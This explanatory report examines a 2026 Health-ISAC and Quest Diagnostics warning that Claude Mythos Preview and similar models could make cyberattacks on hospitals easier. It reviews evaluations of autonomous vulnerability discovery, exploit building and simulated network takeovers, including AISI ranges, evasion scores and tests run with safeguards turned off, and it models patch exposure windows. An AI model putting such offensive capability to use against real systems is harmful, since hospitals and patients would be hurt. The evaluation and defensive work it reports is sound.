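# The Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics warning about Claude Mythos and healthcare cyberattacks

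## Who issued the warning, and what does it say?

In May 2026 the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC) and Quest Diagnostics published a joint warning about Claude Mythos Preview, an artificial intelligence model made by Anthropic. Health-ISAC is a nonprofit through which health organisations warn each other of cyberattacks, and Quest Diagnostics is an American company that runs medical laboratories. Anthropic had announced the model a month earlier but declined to release it to the public because it could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks largely on its own. In Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), the two organisations predicted that similar tools would spread worldwide by late 2026 and that sophisticated attacks on critical services, including hospitals, would become easier to mount.

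The argument is that AI could reduce the skill needed for a cyberattack. Breaking into a network through a flaw that nobody has yet repaired used to take a specialist, and specialists are scarce. If an AI model can do the specialist's work, many more people can attempt such break-ins, and hospitals tend to run a lot of old equipment that is hard to defend.

### The two organisations

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a group of organisations in one industry that warn each other about attacks. The health sector's group, Health-ISAC, deals with physical threats as well as digital ones, according to HEAL Security's *Health-ISAC Releases Its 2024 Annual Report*, but much of its routine work consists of counting cyberattacks and sending alerts. TechTarget's *Healthcare cyberattacks continue to escalate in 2025* reports that Health-ISAC surveyed about 200 healthcare security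 executives and professionals, and tracked 458 ransomware attacks on the sector during 2024. Health-ISAC also sent 105 targeted alerts, some to non-members, about computers left open to remote access from the internet.

Members were already worried about AI in that survey, more than a year before Mythos Preview. Organisations with the largest security budgets and those with the smallest both named AI-enabled attacks as their main concern for 2025, although the membership as a whole ranked ransomware first.

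Quest approaches the problem as a supplier. It performs more than 200 million laboratory tests a year, serves about one in three American adults, and has half of the country's physicians and hospitals as customers, according to Cybernews' *Quest Diagnostics confirms breach of lab systems, patient data now at risk*. A break-in at such a company can affect many hospitals even if the attacker never enters their systems. Denise Anderson, Health-ISAC's chief executive, was referring to this kind of dependence when she told Bank InfoSecurity, a trade publication, that outside partners and legacy systems (old software or equipment that is hard or impossible to update) are "always going to be the biggest risk". Her remarks appear in Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, an extract from that publication's article on the report.

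Health-ISAC's page credits the two organisations and names no individual writers. It is marked TLP:WHITE, a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security organisations use to show how widely a document may be shared. Red confines a document to the people who received it, amber and green allow progressively wider circulation, and white means it "may be shared without restriction", as Health-ISAC puts it on the cover of its *2025 Health Sector Cyber Threat Landscape* (2025). Other bodies now use the label's newer name, TLP:CLEAR.

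### The security terms, on one hospital system

Readers need some vocabulary to follow the report, and a hospital's laboratory results system is a convenient example for explaining it. When a doctor orders a blood test on a ward computer, the order goes to the laboratory through software that people rarely think about until it stops working. The laboratory runs the sample and sends the result back through the same software to the doctor's screen.

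Somewhere in that software, a programmer has made a mistake that would let an outsider do something the designers never intended, such as read other patients' results. Security people call a flaw that an attacker could use a **vulnerability**. Many programming mistakes are just annoying and aren't vulnerabilities.

When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a **patch**, an update that fixes the flaw. The patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Hospitals do not always install patches promptly, because installation can take the results system out of service for a while, and the ward then has to go back to paper and the telephone.

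Sometimes the company does not know about the flaw, so there is no patch for hospitals to install. Such a flaw is called a **zero-day** because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The lack of a patch makes zero-days valuable to attackers, and they have generally been hard to find in well-tested software.

An **exploit** is a working way of using a vulnerability to attack a system. Building one has been a separate skill from finding the vulnerability, because a flaw that looks serious on paper can be very hard to use in practice. Health-ISAC and Quest were alarmed that Mythos Preview could both find vulnerabilities and build exploits with little human involvement.

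**Ransomware** is malicious software that locks systems or data, such as a hospital's test results, until the victim pays. Attackers can use an exploit to get in, but the professionals Health-ISAC surveyed also listed deceptive emails and stolen passwords among their top threats, and neither of those needs a zero-day. A model that is very good at finding software flaws therefore makes one route into a hospital easier but leaves others largely unchanged.

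A real incident resembling the example came to light on October 21, 2026, some five months after the report, when Quest discovered that someone had broken into its Quanum Lab Services Manager, which certain clients use to order tests and look up results. Cybernews reported that the company shut off access and told those clients they could fax paper orders. Sneha S K of Reuters reported in *Laboratory operator Quest reports cyber breach affecting patient records* that Quest believed the intruder had seen some patient records, that the scope was still under investigation, and that the company's business had not suffered materially.

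### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. It was the first time a major developer had judged a system too dangerous to release since OpenAI temporarily held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, so its skill at breaking software is part of a broader skill at writing it. Selected organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws before attackers can reach them. According to Just Security, the aim was to give defenders a head start.

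Published figures for the size of the programme differ. Just Security counts 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services and Apple. TechTarget's article on the report gives 40 authorised organisations. An article from the trade outlet Becker's, reposted in Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026), gives about 50 initial partners, mostly technology giants and leading security firms. These figures are consistent if TechTarget's 40 excludes the 11 founders, which seems the most likely reading.

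When the report appeared, the healthcare sector had heard a great deal about Claude Mythos but had mostly not been able to use it. Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, argued in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that health systems needed to work alongside the AI laboratories and the big cloud companies. On June 2, three weeks after Health-ISAC published the report, Anthropic extended Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations, some of them in healthcare.

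### The four findings

Health-ISAC's page gives a one-paragraph summary followed by four key findings. In substance they are:

- Mythos Preview can discover zero-days and exploit them by itself, at a level no earlier model had reached.
- So capable a model carries a significant risk of misuse, like that of Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel, two products for rehearsing network break-ins that criminals took up for real ones.
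- The technology is unlikely to stay in the West, and Chinese firms should match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.
- Unregulated AI models for discovering vulnerabilities should spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026, either because a developer releases one without restrictions or because someone offers one as open source.

The full document does not appear to be openly available online, despite its permissive marking, and the longer passages in circulation come from the trade press. Becker's Hospital Review drew six points from the text. The most striking is that people with little security training had used the model to generate working exploits overnight. According to the same article, the document also predicts that AI will sharply shorten the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack, so hospitals will have to install patches faster.

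The claim that skill no longer matters rests heavily on the overnight exploits. Becker's attributes the statement about them to "researchers" and does not identify the non-experts. Since few people outside Anthropic and its partners had the model at the time, the likeliest explanation is that Health-ISAC and Quest were passing on an account from inside that circle. Health-ISAC concludes in its summary that Mythos Preview lets non-experts "execute complex exploits independently", but producing a working exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker who wants to shut down a hospital must also get the exploit to the right machine, move through the network without raising an alarm and then do something damaging. The model may well help with those steps too, but the overnight exploits do not by themselves show that an amateur can do all of this against a defended network.

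The longest quotations are in TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, an article by reporter Jill Hughes, and most of them concern control over access. Health-ISAC feared that Anthropic might widen access to the model too soon and cause leaks. It cited Cobalt Strike as the precedent, having joined Microsoft and the tool's owner, Fortra, in a 2023 effort against criminal use of it. "Concerningly," the warning said, claims were already circulating that unauthorised parties had accessed Mythos Preview. It added that a Chinese competitor was potentially already operating, and that open-source reconstructions of the model were gaining attention on public platforms. It concluded that the period in which only vetted defenders held such a capability might be shorter than its designers intended.

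### Date and type of document

Health-ISAC's page for *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* is stamped May 12, 2026, 11:24 AM, but Becker's Hospital Review dates the report to May 18. The earlier date has better support because it comes from the publisher and fits the order of the related posts listed on the page, where the report appears directly above a policy blog of May 11. The report may not have reached reporters until May 18, or Becker's may have taken the date from a later announcement. Either way, May 12 is the safer starting point for measuring the forecasts.

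Becker's calls the publication a whitepaper, which suggests a study, but Health-ISAC calls it a threat bulletin, a type of document it issues regularly and in a recognisable form. Health-ISAC's *Potential Cascading Cybersecurity Impacts of Israeli Strikes on Strategic Iranian Military Targets* (2025), for example, discussed the strikes' possible repercussions for hospitals in NATO countries and urged members to stay on heightened alert. It cited the broadcaster Al Jazeera and the security company SentinelOne, among others. A bulletin of this kind collects what others have published and applies it to one sector. Its writers would reasonably rather warn of something that never happens than stay silent about something that does, and readers should keep that preference in mind when judging the forecasts.

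The Mythos report seems to follow the same method at greater length. Health-ISAC's page describes "joint research into the implications" of the technology and mentions no trial of the model. The evidence in TechTarget's account comes from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The Institute found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. The coverage doesn't describe Quest or Health-ISAC as a user of the model, and healthcare organisations joined Glasswing only in June. One of them may have had undisclosed access through a partner. But if they had run their own tests, they would surely have said so prominently, so they probably worked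 from published sources.

When Health-ISAC and Quest write that the model finds zero-days unaided, they are repeating evidence from Anthropic and the Institute, so their report doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's claim. For some weeks in the spring, it was unclear whether any independent confirmation existed. The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre (CSC) wrote on April 16, in its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), that nobody had yet evaluated the model independently. Health-ISAC and Quest added their own judgement about what the capability meant for healthcare, together with a timetable.

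### Observations and forecasts

Only the finding about zero-days describes something that had already happened. The comparison with Cobalt Strike is an argument by analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the cases are. The other two findings are forecasts.

The three claims about the situation in May 2026 that TechTarget quotes vary in quality. The claim about unauthorised access has outside support, since Just Security also reports that at least one group had got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. The claim about a Chinese competitor is much vaguer. The quoted passage does not name the competitor, and the word "potentially" indicates that the authors did not know whether it was running. The third claim, that open-source reconstructions were gaining traction on a public platform, is evidence of interest in them but not of whether they could find any vulnerabilities.

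The forecasts are specific enough to check, although Health-ISAC does not say when the six to twelve months begin. If they begin on May 12, 2026, the period runs from mid-November 2026 to mid-May 2027. Counting from Anthropic's announcement would move it five weeks earlier. "Match" is also undefined. A Chinese model might equal Mythos Preview on a published test but fall well short of it against real software, or the reverse.

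The forecast about unregulated models gives a date of "mid-to-late 2026", which could arrive before any Chinese firm had caught up, so it is unclear who would supply the tools. The warning may refer to an American developer openly releasing a comparable model, which its phrase about unrestricted rollouts allows for. Anthropic released a public variant of its own model, called Fable, on June 9, according to CHAI (2026), a coalition of health organisations concerned with AI, though a company can release a model to the public and still restrict what it will do. The warning may instead refer to weaker tools, since the finding sets no level of ability that an unregulated model must reach. In that case, the forecast would be much easier to fulfil and much less frightening.

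Health-ISAC's page gives no probabilities for either forecast and does not explain the dates. The usual reasoning is that, as Just Security notes, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by training their own models on the American models' output. That record makes late 2026 or early 2027 plausible. But it covers models in general, so it is weaker evidence about the skill of exploiting software, which a developer might find harder or easier to copy than fluent conversation.

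Government agencies responding to the same news were mostly less alarmed about the present. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw no indication that attackers had a comparable ability to discover vulnerabilities, and the Isle of Man centre saw no immediate threat. Neither position strictly contradicts Health-ISAC, because a Chinese company could have such a model without any criminal being able to use it. There was little disagreement about what would happen next, as the Isle of Man centre also expected other developers to release similar models in the coming months. Health-ISAC and Quest went further mainly by giving dates and suggesting that containment was already failing.

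Some of the starkest language comes from interviews about the report rather than the report itself. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Healthcare InfoSecurity that he feared rapid, coordinated outages across a large region, with several hospitals down at once. None of the report's four findings is that specific.

The report said that whether the technology strengthened security or sped up attacks would "depend entirely" on how well the period of restricted access was managed. That is too strong, even by Health-ISAC's own standards. Anderson responded to the report by telling hospitals to patch faster and to move off legacy systems where they can, which would be strange advice if the outcome depended only on Anthropic and its competitors.

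## What had Mythos Preview been shown to do?

When Health-ISAC and Quest published their report in May 2026, there was good evidence that Mythos Preview could find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them with almost no human help. There was also evidence from a few trials that it could take over a small, poorly defended network. Nobody had shown that it could take over a network that a security team was monitoring. Anthropic supplied nearly all the evidence about vulnerabilities, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no product to sell, ran the network trials.

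### Anthropic's numbers

The thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced in April were zero-days, with some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by the company's security researchers, gives the supporting detail. It describes giving the model a program and a short request to look for a vulnerability, then leaving it to work.

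An attacker could have used the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used for firewalls, to crash machines remotely and repeatedly. The researchers do not claim that the flaw would have let anyone read or change data, so a hospital would have faced an outage rather than stolen records. The search took about a thousand runs of the model, cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

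Some of the other showcase examples are less serious than they sound. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video-processing program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a vulnerability in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate on shared machines, but failed to build an exploit for it.

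The gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, is widest in developing exploits. Anthropic gave both models a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already patched in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. According to a footnote, the test used a stand-in for one part of Firefox without the layers of protection that surround it in the real browser, so success in the test does not amount to breaking into someone's computer. The comparison between the models is still fair because both faced the same stand-in.

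Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a five-level scale, where level five means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs in tests from roughly 7,000 starting points, so complete control was still rare.

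The non-experts in the report's claim about overnight exploits were probably Anthropic engineers "with no formal security training". According to the post, they had asked the model for ways to take control of programs remotely. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried this, how often it failed or what software was involved. An engineer at an AI company is also not a layperson, even without a security background. The anecdote shows that the model can substitute for a specialist's knowledge of exploits, but not how well someone who cannot program would do with it.

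### How much had anyone checked?

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. When Anthropic published its post, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic would not describe the rest while attackers could still use them. The delay was partly deliberate, because Anthropic paid outside security professionals to check the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain free software.

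Those professionals had reviewed 198 reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities is extrapolated from that sample. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of documents describing some of the findings it was keeping secret. Once a document is published, its fingerprint will prove that Anthropic held it in April, but until then the fingerprint proves nothing about the document's contents. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

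Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought this was not enough. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that are not real). She added that withholding the model, without even a limited release for independent evaluation, suited the company's image and kept experts from validating its claims.

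*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, makes a related argument about the 198 reports. The agreement on severity is impressive, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised before anyone filtered its output. A tool that produces thousands of false alarms would be much less useful to an amateur, because skilled people would still have to sort through them.

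The objection about false alarms is sound, and Anthropic's post only partly addresses it. Most of the flaws the post describes make the program visibly fail, so other software can confirm them automatically. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic sent to Mozilla proved to be real. That is reassuring about one class of flaw, but many vulnerabilities cause no crash, such as a mistake that shows one patient's results to another. Khlaaf's complaint about independent evaluation has held up less well, because AISI did get access to the model and published its results that same month.

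### The Institute's simulated attack

AISI built a practice network, "The Last Ones", that imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirms the figure reported in the press, that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

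Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could do this but give little indication of how reliably, since they are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The observed 30% success rate is also probably an underestimate, because AISI capped the amount of text the model could process in each attempt and performance was still improving at the cap.

AISI also gave the model shorter puzzles that each tested one hacking skill. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model had solved any at that level.

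The practice network was an easy target in several respects. Nobody was defending it, it lacked protective software that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network, so the test did not cover getting in from outside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

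The model failed on a different range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computing before properly reaching the industrial part. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The newer version had the same name, so a hospital following the news would have had no obvious sign that the model had improved.

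### From a practice network to a hospital

None of AISI's published ranges imitates a hospital, so any conclusion about hospitals is an inference. A large hospital is harder to attack than "The Last Ones" in one important way, because its security staff or a company it pays is usually watching for intruders. They receive alerts when a computer starts behaving strangely, and they can disconnect it. If an attack takes dozens of steps, they could notice it at any of them. AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would trigger alerts, so its tests didn't show whether the model could avoid detection. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a May statement in which AISI said the evidence did not show how these capabilities would perform against defended company systems.

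In other ways a hospital may be easier to attack. It is likely to have scanners and laboratory machines that run on software nobody updates any more, and some of them cannot run modern protective software. An attacker who reaches one of these machines may be able to use a vulnerability that became public years ago instead of a zero-day. A small clinic with no security staff and a few old machines has a network much like the one Mythos Preview took over. The network of a university hospital with a round-the-clock security team does not resemble it as a whole, although parts of it may.

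Most of the flaws Anthropic described in detail were in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. A laboratory results system is usually a commercial product whose maker keeps the code private. The testing company XBOW found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at spotting possible vulnerabilities, especially when it had the source code, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). This suggests that specialist medical software may be somewhat less exposed than Anthropic's examples imply. But the ward computer that displays the results probably runs one of the major operating systems and browsers in which Anthropic reported finding flaws.

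### Was it a real advance?

Some critics accepted that Mythos Preview could do these things but denied that the abilities were new. The most widely cited evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, showed some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reported that the models "recovered much of the same analysis" and argued that the important factor is the expertise built into the system around a model rather than the model itself.

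According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, AISLE gave Fort's models the relevant stretch of code and hints about what to look for. All eight then recognised a fairly simple flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE did not ask any of them to build a working exploit. Semgrep, another security company, tried a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. But AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a small model, after building software to narrow the search.

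These experiments suggest that an expert can get a cheap model to do part of what Mythos Preview does, but they don't address Health-ISAC and Quest's concern about people who are not experts. According to the forum essay, AISLE has a commercial interest in the argument, and Schneier, who relied on AISLE's work in calling Mythos "marketing hype", advises the company. Anthropic also has a commercial interest.

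The critics have a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with more than 500 zero-days, as the writer Cal Newport noted in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. On a well-known security benchmark, the new model scored 83.1% against the old one's 66.6%, a solid improvement on an existing ability. Carlini and colleagues more or less concede this, reporting that Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. One practitioner quoted in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) joked that companies panicking about missing out on Mythos could run an ordinary model on their own code and would have "freaked out anyway" at what it found. But Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at building exploits by itself, and Newport's comparison leaves out how that changed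 with Mythos Preview.

A scan with Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a data transfer program that is one of the most widely used open-source projects in the world. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that the model found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools had, according to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*. But those earlier tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl, so there may have been little left to find.

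The result for Firefox was the opposite. Its developers fixed 423 security vulnerabilities in April 2026, and the forum essay attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview. A browser is far larger and more complicated than curl, and in that respect is closer to the systems a hospital depends on. The fixes also partly address the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed the findings, because developers normally fix only real flaws.

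OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that Mythos Preview did not stay unmatched for long. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks in an AISI test, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that is practically the same result as Mythos Preview's 3 in 10. The forum essay reports a much larger gap on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit. Mythos Preview achieved complete control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 with one or two.

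The report's first finding was right about exploits, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of anything before it, but somewhat overstated if it meant that finding zero-days was new. The sceptics' view offered hospitals little comfort, because if cheaper models could already do much of the same work, keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected hospitals less than Health-ISAC supposed.

### The December 2026 test

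AISI's tests soon became too easy. AISI spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. AISI had deliberately left a way through "The Last Ones" but not through "Zero Energy", so a model would have to find a route that the designers did not know existed.

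On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardened cyber range, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Within eight months, the best result had gone from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a well-protected one.

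Several of the limits from April still applied. AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards for the public versions of these models. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once inside a network than of whether it can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

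"Zero Energy" also had no old equipment, which makes the result more worrying for a hospital. Peter Haigh, the British centre's deputy chief technology officer, wrote a companion post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own. But he also wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could get past a capable security team.

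Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has published a little evidence on that last question. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, though not fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that never got through "Zero Energy". On these figures, GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, although it was much better at breaking into systems.

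## How does faster exploitation change a hospital's risk?

Health-ISAC and Quest expected models like Mythos Preview to hurt hospitals mainly by shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack. How much this raises a hospital's risk depends on how quickly it installs patches, but the increase is not largest for the slowest hospitals.

### The exposure window

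When the maker of the laboratory results system releases a patch, attackers learn that the system has a flaw, and some start building an exploit. Meanwhile, the hospital tests the patch and waits for a quiet hour to install it. If the attackers finish first, they can use the exploit against the hospital until it installs the patch, which makes the exploit useless there.

The length of that dangerous period is the **exposure window**:

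max(0, *p* − *e*)

Here *p* is the day the hospital installs the patch and *e* is the day a working exploit first exists, both counted from the day the maker releases the patch. The zero covers the case where the hospital patches before an exploit exists, because exposure can't be negative.

Suppose a hospital patches a vulnerability on day 30. If a human specialist finishes an exploit on day 20, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If an AI model finishes one on day 1, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, nearly three times as long, even though its patching schedule hasn't changed. To get back to 10 days, it would have to patch by day 11.

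The same change affects faster and slower hospitals quite differently. These figures, in days, are illustrative too:

| Hospital patches on | Exploit on day 20 | Exploit on day 1 | Exploit 7 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| Day 30 | 10 | 29 | 37 |
| Day 200 | 180 | 199 | 207 |

If an exploit appears on day 1 instead of day 20, a hospital that patches on day 15 goes from no exposure to two weeks of it. A hospital that patches on day 200 was already exposed for six months, and its exposure grows by about a tenth. Faster exploitation therefore mostly takes away the advantage of organisations that were patching reasonably well.

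Anthropic's Firefox test is directly relevant to *e* because Mythos Preview was building exploits for vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already patched. The test used a simplified browser, but its results suggest that the specialist's 20 days in the example could shrink a great deal.

The formula measures the opportunity to attack, not how many people take it. The only group with the exploit may have no interest in hospitals, or the vulnerable program may not be reachable from the internet. AI could also increase the number of attackers, because if building an exploit takes less skill, more people are likely to have one on any given day of the window.

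### Why patching can't stop a zero-day

With a zero-day, *e* is negative, as in the last column of the table. Even a hospital that installs the patch within minutes of its release has already been exposed for seven days, when no patch was available. Patching quickly shortens only the part of the window after the release.

Before then, containment helps by limiting how far an intruder can get, and it doesn't require knowing which flaw the attacker used. A hospital can restrict its laboratory results system to communicating with the laboratory's machines and the ward computers, so an attacker who takes over that system has no direct route to the pharmacy or the backups. Staff can also watch for unusual traffic and disconnect the system, provided the wards know how to work without it.

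Containment can also fail. OpenAI's models got through AISI's hardened "Zero Energy" network, though nobody was defending it. Dividing up a network probably protects a hospital best when someone is also monitoring the boundaries between its parts.

### When patches arrive faster than staff can install them

When a hospital installs a patch also depends on how much other work its staff have. Suppose 40 urgent patches arrive each month and staff can install 30. The backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year, which is four months' work. If staff install patches in order of arrival, a patch that arrives then waits about four months, even though staff are working as fast as before. Hiring enough people to install 40 a month would stop the backlog growing but would not reduce it.

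Organisations were already falling behind on patching before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined how more than 13,000 organisations in all industries handled the flaws on a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list, which includes only those that attackers have already used. In 2025 the median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this more to volume than to laziness, since defenders patched more machines before a flaw reached the list than they had in 2024.

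Verizon also found what may be a practical limit on how fast organisations can patch. In each of the four years it compared, organisations still had 60% to 70% of the listed vulnerabilities open a week after detecting them, despite years of new tools and pressure from regulators. If that limit is real, telling hospitals to patch within days will achieve little unless they also change how they patch.

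AI can lengthen the queue of patches even when defenders use it, because each real flaw they find needs a patch. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), found that the number of published vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were newly found to be using rose only 10%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published vulnerabilities, and attackers had used just one of those.

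Garrity takes these figures as a sign that the alarm was overdone. If a good share of the remaining findings are real, the figures also suggest that much of the patching work from Glasswing had yet to reach hospitals. Because a hospital has to guess which few flaws attackers will choose, it can't safely leave most of its backlog unpatched.

### How quickly do attackers move?

Exploitation was speeding up long before Mythos Preview. Google's threat researchers put the average time from a patch to the first attack at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning attacks began on average a week before the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were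 the direct result of AI, so most of this acceleration happened without attackers using a Mythos-class model.

The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch, because a few zero-days used for months beforehand would pull it down far enough. Garrity looked at 495 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers were using about 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

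Health-ISAC quotes its own Denise Anderson as warning that the speed of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would increase "exponentially". A one-third fall in the median is a big change for half a year, but it is not exponential, and the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication hardly changed from 2024 and 2025. These data stop at the end of June, when few people outside Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview, so they are a useful baseline for the warning but can't refute it.

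VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that attackers had used about 39% of the 495 flaws within a month of the flaws' publication. If each patch came out the day its flaw was published, a hospital that installed every patch within a month would have fixed the other 61% before the first known attack. The true share is probably below 61%, since some attacks go unnoticed for a while.

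About 30% of the flaws in VulnCheck's figures were more than a year old when attackers were first seen using them. Old flaws are worth an attacker's time only if many machines still have them, and many hospital machines do. A model that makes exploits easier to write could make it worthwhile to attack old flaws that nobody had bothered with, although the figures don't show that this has happened.

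Garrity describes a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, that calls for patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, for example when attackers are already using the flaw or the affected system faces the internet. CISA's directives bind federal agencies, not private hospitals, but three days is a demanding target for anyone, given how many flaws the organisations in Verizon's data had still not patched after seven.

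### How quickly do hospitals patch?

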